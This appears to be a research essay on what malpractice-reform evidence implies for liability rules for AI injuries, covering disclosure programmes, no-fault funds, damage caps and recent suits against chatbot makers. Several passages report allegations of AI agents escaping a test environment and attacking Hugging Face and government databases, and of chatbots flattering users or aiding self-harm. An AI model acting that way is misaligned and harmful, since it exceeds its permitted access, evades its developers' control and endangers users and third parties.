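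Critics had doubted that disclosure would work where several insurers had to agree. At Michigan, the university employs nearly all the doctors and owns the insurer, so one organisation can admit fault and pay. Erlanger is a useful case because its doctors were not hospital employees and bought their own insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*.

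All these hospitals volunteered. A hospital that chooses to admit its mistakes probably has managers who already take complaints seriously, and comparing it with hospitals that didn't volunteer can't fully account for that. The Massachusetts study corrects for differences that were already visible in the hospitals' claims, but not for changes that came with the programme, such as a new chief executive who starts disclosure and improves safety in the same year.

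Newer work has not settled how a reluctant hospital would behave. The federal Medicare agency now requires hospitals to state whether they have an evidence-based programme. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, welcome the rule but say that few organisations carry out the process reliably. They also report that the Australian state of Victoria found it hard to apply a legal duty of openness to such varied cases, and warn that a mandate can lead hospitals to comply only superficially.

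### Why disclosure did not bankrupt hospitals

Many experts expected disclosure to be ruinous. Studdert, Mello and colleagues argued in 2007 that malpractice insurance is affordable only because most badly injured patients never sue, and that routine disclosure could change that. A slide from *The 7th Annual Communication, Apology and Resolution Forum* (2019), held by MACRMI, the alliance that promotes CARe, quotes a 2004 prediction that Michigan's programme would bankrupt the hospitals within five years.

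The arithmetic behind that fear is sound. In the earlier example, 1,000 negligent injuries led to nine payments of $400,000, or $3.6 million. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues report a median payment of $75,000 under CARe in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*. A programme that found all 1,000 injuries and paid $75,000 for each would cost $75 million. To stay within the original $3.6 million, it could pay only 48 patients, about five times as many as before, and the other 952 would get nothing.

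Since costs did not rise, the hospitals must have paid for only a small part of the negligent injuries expected from record reviews. Mello and colleagues' figures support this. The four hospitals put 989 events through the programme between 2013 and 2015 and judged that 91% did not qualify for compensation. At Erlanger, 65% of the events involved no error. Physicians who reviewed New York hospital records from 1984 attributed 27.6% of injuries from treatment to negligence, about three times the share that qualified in Massachusetts. The two figures measure different things, and medicine improved between 1984 and 2013. But a hospital that investigates itself saves money whenever it concludes that its care was reasonable, and the New York reviewers had no stake in the answer.

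Patients may also accept less than a court would award. The median payment in Massachusetts was a third of the national median of about $225,000 for successful malpractice suits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. Some of the gap is expected, because patients with small losses can't find a lawyer, so they never appear in the national figure. At Erlanger, 43% of the cases that involved an error ended with an apology and no money. In 2011, law professor Gabriel Teninbaum compared Michigan's approach to "cooling the mark out", a con artist's term for calming the victim so that he doesn't go to the police.

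Richard Boothman, the lawyer who designed the Michigan programme, warned at the Massachusetts forum that a hospital whose main aim is to cut claims will disclose selectively and open itself to accusations of exploiting patients. The Massachusetts alliance asks its members to follow the process in "every case, every time" and encourages patients to bring a lawyer (Van Niel and Woodward 2021, *Are Communication and Resolution Programs the Wave of the Future?*). At Michigan, many patients' lawyers now charge by the hour when the hospital has admitted an error, which leaves patients with more of the money than a contingency fee would.

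Michigan also paid fewer claims, an average of 31.7 a year after the programme began, down from 53.2 before it. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including fewer injuries, patients who were satisfied with an honest account, and the hospitals' refusal to settle weak claims. The cause matters a great deal for deterrence. A drop in injuries would mean the programme worked as it should. But if there were just as many injuries, the hospitals were paying 59% less, relative to revenue, for the same harm, which is a bigger cut than most damage caps achieve.

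### Did patients become safer?

Incident reports at Michigan rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Staff who expected punishment would not have reported so much, and a hospital can't fix problems it doesn't know about. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that these investigations reveal dangers, including badly behaved doctors, that a legal defence tends to hide. That is plausible, but the paper was written by people who design and promote such programmes, and the rise in reports doesn't show that injuries fell.

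Thomas Gallagher, a doctor who has studied disclosure for many years, told reporters in 2018 that the link between disclosure and safety was "largely theoretical". A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found five studies of disclosure programmes and apology laws, three of which reported fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling. None of the review's 17 studies of remedies measured deaths or injuries among patients.

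A self-insured hospital still pays for every injury it admits, but individual doctors have less incentive to prevent injuries than they would under lawsuits. Michigan usually settles in the hospital's name, so few of its doctors appear in the federal register of malpractice payments. This removes a strong reason for doctors to resist disclosure, and the hospital can still discipline them through its own review of their work.

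### Apologies without investigation or payment

Most states have adopted a much cheaper measure, an apology law, which stops a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. Many of these laws cover only expressions of sympathy, so "I'm sorry you're in pain" is protected, but "I gave you the wrong dose" may not be.

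Ho and Liu (2011) used the federal register of malpractice payments to compare states with and without these laws. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, payments were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states that had one. The register records only claims that ended in payment, so we can't tell from it whether more patients sued and lost.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi had better data for *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). A national insurer gave them its records of all claims, paid and unpaid, for 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. Apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons. These results may not hold for other specialties, but they are evidence against the claim that protecting apologies reduces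 suits.

An apology can prompt suits by alerting patients to mistakes they had not suspected. Suppose 30 of 1,000 negligently injured patients would sue without an apology, and a sincere apology dissuades six of them. If apologies also alert 100 patients who had suspected nothing, and ten of those sue, the number of suits rises from 30 to 34. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient's lawyer can now look for the mistake in the medical records and hire an expert to explain it. An apology alone also leaves the patient with lost wages and bills, whereas a disclosure programme answers the patient's questions and offers to cover the losses.

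This may also explain why surgeons' claims did not change. Even without an apology, a patient can tell that a surgeon operated on the wrong knee, but may never find out that a doctor misread a blood test.

An increase in suits after apology laws is a failure only if the aim was to reduce suits. If the extra claims came from patients injured by negligence, the laws raised expected liability where it had been too low. We can't tell from McMichael and colleagues' finding whether the extra claims had merit.

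### How four no-fault funds work

New Zealand replaced most injury suits with a public insurance scheme in 1974. The scheme covers all kinds of accidents, and since 2005 it has paid for injuries from medical treatment whether or not anyone made an error. The American funds are much narrower. Virginia and Florida set up theirs in the late 1980s, when obstetricians were struggling to get insurance. Congress created the vaccine fund in 1986, after suits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven manufacturers out of the market.

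| Fund | Who pays in | What the claimant must show | What still discourages carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Workers, through a levy on earnings, and taxpayers | Treatment caused an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it | Complaints to a patients' commissioner, and professional discipline |
| Florida | Doctors, at a flat annual rate that is much higher for obstetricians who join, and hospitals, by number of births | Lack of oxygen or physical force around delivery injured the brain or spinal cord and left the child with permanent, substantial mental and physical impairment | Review of each case by state regulators |
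| Virginia | Doctors, hospitals and liability insurers | A similar birth injury, with severe lasting disability | Review of each case by state regulators |
| US vaccine fund | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents | An injury on an official list within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused some other injury | Federal licensing and inspection of manufacturers |

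In none of the four does a contributor with a bad record pay more than one with a good record.

New Zealand comes closest to what supporters of no-fault hope for. Its scheme has accepted roughly 60% of claims for treatment injuries since error stopped being a criterion. In *Health Affairs*, Bismark and Paterson (2006) put the scheme's administrative costs at about 10% of spending. In Studdert and colleagues' American sample, lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar patients received, or about a third of the total.

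Most New Zealanders whose injuries would qualify for no-fault compensation never claim, perhaps because they don't know that treatment caused the harm. They don't need a lawyer to claim, but they may still need someone to tell them what happened, as early disclosure programs do.

It is hard to tell whether New Zealand's hospitals are less careful without the threat of suits. A review of hospital records for 1998 found injuries from treatment in 12.9% of admissions. In two countries where patients can sue, similar reviews found 16.6% in Australia and 10.8% at two London hospitals. The methods differed too much for the ranking to be meaningful, but if New Zealand's hospitals were much less careful, its rate would probably have been well above both. American figures are far lower because the reviewers used a narrower definition of injury.

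### The birth-injury funds

Virginia's and Florida's funds gave obstetricians what they wanted by keeping insurance available and lowering premiums, according to a 2005 study by Bovbjerg summarised in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The funds handled fewer claims than expected, 196 in Florida over eight years and 30 in Virginia over nine, which was too few to show any effect on safety. Virginia's participating doctors performed slightly fewer caesareans than others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

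Few families claimed because the law defines eligible injuries narrowly. In Florida, a child with severe physical disability but normal intelligence does not qualify. Nor does a child whose brain injury began before labour, and doctors often can't tell when it began. So under the fund, disputes were about diagnosis and timing instead of carelessness.

Florida's fund has accepted fewer than half of the petitions it has received, but some of those families wanted to be refused. A family whose child qualifies for the fund generally loses the right to sue, and a suit over a lifetime of care can bring far more money. In these cases the parents dispute the hospital's claim that the child qualifies.

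The *Miami Herald* and ProPublica reported in 2021 that parents of children covered by the fund had to fight for wheelchairs, medicine and home nursing while the fund built up investments of nearly $1.5 billion. The legislature responded that year by raising the one-time payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000, including for families already in the fund, and by giving a parent a seat on the board.

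Florida's and Virginia's funds were also accused of making Medicaid pay for care that the funds owed the children. Virginia's settled for $20.7 million in 2018, and Florida's agreed to pay $51 million in 2022. Like any insurer, a fund saves money by paying less, and its beneficiaries can't switch to another fund or, usually, sue the hospital instead. Independent oversight therefore seems to matter as much as eligibility rules.

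### The vaccine fund

The vaccine fund has compensated about half the claims it has decided, roughly 12,000 out of 25,000. The share would be higher without some 5,000 claims that vaccines caused autism, which the court rejected after a few test cases. Claimants' lawyers have received roughly a tenth of the money. The fund pays them even when a claim fails, if the claim was reasonable, so people with small claims can find a lawyer more easily than they could for a malpractice suit.

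But the fund has not been quick. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken about five and a half years on average. Malpractice claims take four to five. The autism claims raised the fund's average because they waited years for the test cases, but other claims were slow too. Claims over injuries on the official list can be simple. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused the illness, and both sides hire experts to argue about it much as they would in court. Most compensation now comes from settlements in which the government doesn't concede that the vaccine was to blame.

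The fund probably does little to reduce safety because regulators test vaccines before sale and inspect the factories. Each vaccine is also the same for everyone, so health agencies can detect a fault by comparing large numbers of people. Removing suits from a product without such checks would be riskier.

### Paying quickly and charging the right party

Hospitals that contribute to a shared fund have little financial reason to prevent injuries. If 100 hospitals of equal size split the cost of a fund that pays $75,000 per injury, a hospital that prevents one injury lowers its own contributions by only $750. If the precaution costs $2,500 for each injury it prevents, the hospital loses money by taking it. A hospital that paid for its own injuries would save an average of $3,750 for each injury prevented, even if it compensated only one injured patient in 20, so the precaution would be worth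 taking.

Disclosure at a self-insured hospital therefore preserves more of the incentive than a shared fund does, though it reaches far fewer patients than New Zealand's scheme. The incentive disappears if the hospital can decide without challenge that most injuries were nobody's fault. An outside review of a sample of its decisions, like the record reviews in New York, would show how often that happens, but none of the programmes described here has published one.

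A no-fault fund could also charge each contributor according to its claims record. Workers' compensation in America works this way for large employers. An injured employee doesn't have to prove fault, and insurers base a large employer's premium on its own claims. Viscusi, who co-wrote the apology study, estimated with Michael Moore in 1989 that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without the scheme. Large employers and large hospitals have enough injuries for their records to be meaningful, but individual doctors don't. In the 1990s, members of the team that studied claims in Utah and Colorado proposed a no-fault scheme for medical injuries there, with hospitals paying according to their own records. Neither state adopted it.

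## Where AI injuries differ from medical injuries

Most malpractice studies concern an insured professional who injures patients one at a time, follows the customs of an old profession, and keeps a record that the patient can request. Few AI developers fit that description. A large developer bears most of its own losses and can repeat the same fault across millions of users, so weaker liability would probably change its behaviour more than damages caps changed doctors'. A start-up that can't pay its victims has little to fear from liability of any strength. The malpractice findings apply most directly to doctors who use AI, because their patients still sue them under malpractice law.

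### What courts have accepted

The fullest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of her claims go ahead. Because the defendants had asked to dismiss the case before anyone had heard evidence, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her rulings therefore concern what a claimant may argue and do not decide what happened.

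The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, so product liability could not apply. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. The maker of a violent video game, for example, is not normally liable as a manufacturer when a player copies the violence. Conway let Garcia use product liability to challenge how the company had built the app, but not what the chatbots said. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its chatbots imitate human habits such as stuttering.

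Conway also accepted these grounds:

- Negligence. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Garcia had no authority for her other argument, that the company's control over the app gave it a duty like a hospital's towards a patient in its custody.
- Failure to warn. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.
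- Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for children under 16. This claim survived mainly because neither side had argued the point properly.
- Deceptive trade practices, because many of the chatbots insisted that they were real people.

She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Character Technologies argued more broadly that a chatbot's output is speech that users have a constitutional right to receive. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Another court may disagree, and if free speech protects a chatbot's output, many of these suits will fail whatever liability rules a state adopts.

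The parties later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the ruling will encourage lawyers to bring more cases. It says early victories may give claimants false hope, but it also raises the possibility that "plaintiff lawyers will overrun and extinguish the AI industry". More cases have followed, and OpenAI alone now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

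### Who pays

Insurance shielded most doctors from the cost of their mistakes, but a large AI company has far less protection. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay more than 50 times $300 million to settle claims over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), from the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts it at $16.7 billion and raises the possibility that OpenAI itself could go bankrupt.

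A large developer is more like a self-insured hospital than an insured surgeon, so Zabinski and Black's findings on hospital injuries are the better guide to how weaker liability might affect AI injuries.

Character Technologies is at the other extreme. Once valued at a billion dollars, it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In bankruptcy, people with injury claims generally rank alongside other unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral.

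The prospect of bankruptcy weakens a company's incentive to take care. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and its product has a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 million of injuries. A $5 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth having, because it would prevent $10 million of harm on average. But the start-up can lose no more than $20 million, so going without the safeguard costs it only $2 million on average, which is less than the safeguard's price. Stricter liability would not change that calculation, and neither would a damages cap of $20 million or more.

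People harmed by a company that has failed look for a richer defendant. The founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot at Google, left to start the company, and returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating it. Publishing technology that the founders then imitated would not have been enough. Garcia could also sue Google for knowingly assisting the company, since it had allegedly tailored its computing services to the company's needs and its employees had studied the dangers of the underlying model.

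This is close to the line Congress drew for suppliers of implant materials in 1998, but the 1998 Act lets an uninvolved supplier out of the case early, while Google had to keep defending itself. If courts clear AI suppliers only after years of litigation, some may stop serving risky customers, as DuPont did.

Some losses would be larger than any company could pay. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI's agents have also attacked foreign government databases holding health information. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices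 and give up any profits from them, but he is not asking for compensation (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

One of the two grounds for Bonta's suit is public nuisance, conduct that endangers the community at large. A judge can order a company to stop a nuisance before it causes a catastrophe, so the remedy works even if the company could never pay for the damage. Weil proposed punitive damages after near misses for the same reason. When Bonta filed the suit, no judge had decided whether careless testing of AI models is a public nuisance.

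### What insurers will cover

Malpractice insurers price their policies from decades of closed claims, but almost no comparable record exists for AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, searched 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries from software, medical or not. Private settlements add little, because insurers rarely learn the sums. Developers also replace their models so often that old claims involve products no longer on sale.

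One fault in an AI model can affect many of an insurer's customers at once, and more data would not solve that problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 surgeons, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and because the surgeons' mistakes are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. Suppose instead that it covers 1,000 businesses that all rely on the same AI model, with a 1% chance each year that the model fails and costs each of them $1 million. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but once in a hundred years, on average, the insurer owes $1 billion. It has to hold that much in reserve or buy reinsurance, and charge higher premiums to cover the expense.

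In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

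Others have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. An American start-up, AIUC, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. An insurer that tests first can charge a safer firm less before anyone is hurt, which malpractice insurers could not do. But data-breach insurers had the same opportunity and, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, made little use of it.

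If insurers' exclusions for AI spread, a hospital or shop that uses AI will have to bear its own losses or find a specialist policy. That strengthens the incentive to choose safe tools, but it also leaves more victims of small firms unable to collect compensation.

### One fault and many victims

Each malpractice case depends on its own facts and needs its own experts, but people injured by an AI system may all be complaining about the same design. Suppose proving the design defective costs $3 million, each claimant's own part of the case costs another $30,000, and each claimant has a 30% chance of winning $500,000. A lawyer charging a one-third fee expects to collect $50,000 per claimant. No lawyer would take the case for one claimant. With 150 claimants, the cost of proving the defect comes to $20,000 each and the lawyer breaks even. With 300, the lawyer makes $10,000 on each.

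The finding that 2% or 3% of negligently injured patients make a claim may therefore be a poor guide to AI. A widespread fault could bring claims from a large share of its victims, while one that injures a few dozen people might bring none. California courts have already combined many of the dozen earlier suits that the organisation Tech Justice Law brought against OpenAI, and the organisation expects four new ones to join them (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

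Several of these suits concern children. Tech Justice Law (2026) is suing OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old, and *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports allegations that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. A child has no earnings to lose, so most of what a family can claim is noneconomic. In Florida, where Garcia sued, parents can recover for their own pain and suffering but generally not for the savings the child would have built up as an adult. A malpractice-style cap of $250,000 would reduce the lawyer's expected fee in the example to $25,000, less than the $30,000 cost of the claimant's own part of the case. The lawyer would therefore expect to lose money on each family, no matter how many joined together.

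Scale also changes the cost of preventing an injury. In the earlier hospital example, each injury cost the hospital $1,200 under the cap, so a precaution costing $2,500 per injury prevented was no longer worth taking. Suppose a chatbot injures 2,000 people a year and a single $5 million correction would stop this. The correction also costs $2,500 per injury prevented in the first year, but because it keeps working, that falls to $833 after three years, which is less than $1,200. By contrast, a hospital that prevents injuries by employing an extra nurse has to pay the nurse every year.

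Developers have much less incentive to prevent injuries when doing so reduces revenue. The states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to hold users' attention. If a less flattering chatbot earned 5 cents a year less from each of 200 million users, the developer would lose $10 million a year, or $5,000 for each of the 2,000 injuries. At malpractice rates of claiming and payment, the change would not be financially worthwhile even without a cap.

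State attorneys general can add to what AI companies pay for harm. Eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. The eight are asking for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Such suits can go ahead even if no lawyer expects a fee from any particular victim. A cap on damages would not limit the penalties, which can grow with the number of people affected. California's unfair competition law, which Attorney General Bonta is using over the Hugging Face attack, allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted a million misled users as a million violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Malpractice has no equivalent, because states deal with bad doctors mainly through their licensing boards.

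It is hard to say whether the suits are making chatbots safer. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. Litigation may have hastened the launch, but so may bad publicity and the prospect of new laws, and there is no similar company that wasn't sued to compare OpenAI with.

### No established profession

Unlike doctors, AI developers can't avoid liability by following their profession's usual practice. Their methods change every year, and in most fields a court may find a whole industry careless. In one American case, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm in 1928 because neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held these owners responsible because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a precaution that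 reasonable care requires.

In its first response to California's suit, OpenAI came close to arguing that it had followed industry custom. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That would be a strong defence in a malpractice case if the other labs worked in the same way, but in an ordinary negligence case it would only be evidence for the jury to weigh.

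Since there is no professional standard, the states are mostly holding OpenAI to its own promises. The eight attorneys general say that it advertised a harmful product as safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' examples include a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, which OpenAI did not keep, and the app's rating as suitable for users of 12 or 13 and over. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its models and how securely it contained them. Such a claim is easier to prove than negligence, because a judge only has to compare a statement with the facts. But it gives a company a reason to promise less, unless the law requires every developer to publish a safety plan.

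Nearly all AI developers are currently unsure what a court would consider careless, so by Frakes and Jena's reasoning, a cap on damages would affect them more than it affected doctors.

### Who holds the evidence

Medical records are written by the hospital staff who treated the patient. A chatbot's log is better evidence in one way, since it contains every word of the conversation, and Garcia could quote her son's last messages in her complaint. But the log only shows what the chatbot produced, not why. Mello and Guha found that claimants have to show how and why software made an error, and that many cases failed because the claimant could not identify a specific design flaw. The developer holds the information that would help, such as test results, training decisions and reports of earlier incidents.

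Even a state can have trouble getting this information. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and cooperated with his office. A family has no subpoena power until it sues, and it may need the information to decide whether to sue.

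Once a court orders the developer to open its files, AI should be easier to examine than surgery. Nobody can repeat an operation to find out how often it goes wrong, but a developer that has kept the old version of a model can run the same conversation 10,000 times, count the dangerous replies, and do the same with a safer version. The results could settle whether a fault was common and whether a better design was available, questions that in medicine depend on the opinions of hired experts.

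Firms may choose not to study the risks of their AI, which would weaken deterrence. Garcia's allegation that Google's employees had researched the risks helped her to show that Google knew of them. A lawyer could reasonably warn a company that any internal safety study could be used against it in court, much as lawyers advise device makers against improving a product during a suit.

### Victims who never used the product

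AI systems can injure people who never chose to use them, whereas doctors mostly injure their own patients. In April 2025 a gunman killed people at Florida State University, and the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

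Florida law gives strangers some basis to sue. The state's supreme court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. In 2022 a Florida trial judge treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit claiming that the app had distracted a Lyft driver who hit the plaintiff. Conway relied on that ruling in Garcia's case. She also held that a company's duty can arise from a general, foreseeable danger, without any special relationship with the victim. The widow can use this reasoning, but her case is harder because another person's crime came between the chatbot and the death, and another federal judge does not have to follow Conway.

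Hugging Face also had no part in OpenAI's test. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If judges accept that argument, developers will find it hard to defend themselves by saying their systems were unpredictable, a defence that California has also restricted by statute.

People who don't use an AI product depend on the law more than its customers do, because they have no subscription to cancel. Parents who read about a dangerous chatbot can delete the app, and the developer loses a subscriber.

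### Doctors who use AI

When a doctor relies on software, malpractice law and product liability both apply, and the patient may have to choose between them. Some of the cases that Mello and Guha reviewed concern software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a badly designed ordering screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. In other cases, patients sued over software inside devices such as infusion pumps and surgical microscopes, usually blaming the people who maintained or programmed the devices. When the fault is administrative, like an Atlanta hospital's failure to update a microscope's software, the patient can sue for ordinary negligence, outside the special rules for malpractice.

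The hardest cases arise when software advises a doctor. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening programme classified a young man with a family history of heart defects as normal, and he died weeks later. The court allowed the malpractice claim against his physicians to go to trial because they arguably should have checked the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software's developer, which was not a health care provider under state law and whose licence left the final decision to the physicians. The contract therefore gave this developer much of the protection that the RISE Act would give all developers of professional tools. Other courts have let negligence claims against software developers proceed, so the result varies with the state and the contract.

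For now, the doctor is usually easier to hold liable than the developer, and the evidence on malpractice, including the effects of damage caps and insurance, applies directly to claims against doctors. The developer may pay nothing, although only the developer can correct the software for everyone.

Malpractice law also gives doctors a reason to ignore good advice from AI. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is generally safe from liability, whatever the software recommended, but one who follows an unusual recommendation may be liable if the patient is harmed. The safest course is to use AI only to confirm the usual treatment. Juries may be more forgiving than this implies. When Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 members of the public to judge such cases, respondents tended to excuse a doctor who had followed unusual AI advice that turned out to be wrong.

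Who chose the tool may matter as well. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues gave invented cases to eight lawyers experienced in health law. The lawyers expected a doctor who had chosen an AI tool independently to check it more carefully than one whose hospital required it, and thought patients would be quicker to sue over a tool the doctor had chosen. If courts agree with these predictions, responsibility will move towards hospitals as they make AI part of routine work. Sage and Underhill want hospitals to bear malpractice liability anyway.

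Hospitals can pass some of this liability on to developers. Mello and Guha advise them to negotiate contracts in which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misuse. In 2024 they thought hospitals had the bargaining power to get these terms. A start-up may not have enough money to pay what it promised, so they also suggest requiring developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. The new insurance exclusions could make that requirement harder to meet.

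Some patients now rely on AI for medical advice without consulting a doctor. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a licensed doctor had drawn up the same schedule, California's malpractice cap for a death, $650,000 in 2026, would limit the parents' noneconomic damages, but the cap does not protect OpenAI because it has no licence.

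## Procedures for AI injuries tested against the evidence

The most important rules a legislature could adopt for AI injuries are probably those that change how many victims file claims. If only 2% or 3% of injured people file, a developer can ignore most of the harm it causes, however much courts would award. Studies of malpractice reform provide little evidence on how to raise that share, because legislators designed nearly all of the reforms studied to reduce claims.

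The table gives the likeliest effect of eight rules, assuming the rest of the law stays the same.

| Rule | Claims | Firm's cost | Injuries | Evidence from malpractice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage cap | Fewer | Lower | More, if the cap is low | Strong on claims and payments, weak on injuries |
| Expert panel | Little change | Slightly higher per claim | Little change | Several studies, all from the 1980s |
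| Certificate of merit | Fewer | Lower | Possibly more | Counts of lawsuits in a few states |
| Notice and time to fix | Fewer lawsuits | Lower | Depends on whether a fix cancels earlier claims | No study isolates it |
| Safe harbour for audited firms | Fewer | Lower | Depends on the audit | Guideline defences, which doctors hardly used |
| Incident reports and logs | More, if victims hear of them | Higher | Fewer | Indirect, from apology laws and hospital disclosure |
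| Early offers | Fewer lawsuits | Similar or lower | Unknown | A few hospital systems |
| Fund with charges based on each firm's record | More | Depends on the charges | Fewer, if the charges are steep | Workers' compensation, not malpractice |

### One fault under several rules

Suppose a developer learns before release that a fault in its product will injure 10,000 people, who will lose $50,000 each. Removing the fault would cost $20 million and prevent $500 million of harm. A firm that cares only about money compares the $20 million with what it expects to pay in damages.

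| Rule | Victims who claim | Victims paid | Payment each | Firm expects to pay | Does it remove the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuits | 200 | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | No |
| Compulsory notice to users | 2,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 million | Yes |
| Notice, with a $15,000 cap | 2,000 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $15 million | No |
| Notice, with a gate that halves claims | 1,000 | 500 | $50,000 | $25 million | Yes |
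| Notice, with both | 1,000 | 500 | $15,000 | $7.5 million | No |

The first row uses a claim rate of 2%, close to what researchers found among negligently injured patients in New York, Utah and Colorado. In the other rows, the firm has to tell its users about the fault, and 20% of victims file claims. The 20% figure is a guess, but if half of all claims succeed, the firm will remove the fault as long as at least 8% of victims file claims.

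The gate in the example stops both good and bad claims. A gate that stopped only losing claims would leave the firm's bill at $50 million. But without the notice, the firm would expect to pay $5 million even with a perfect gate, and the gate would not remove the fault.

### A cap on damages

Caps on malpractice damages reduced the number and size of payments, and a cap on AI damages would almost certainly do the same. How much a cap weakens prevention depends on its level. In the example, the firm removes the fault under any cap above $20,000. A typical malpractice cap of $250,000 on noneconomic damages would make no difference there, because no victim loses that much. It would matter in the AI cases that have reached American courts so far, many of which concern the death of a child.

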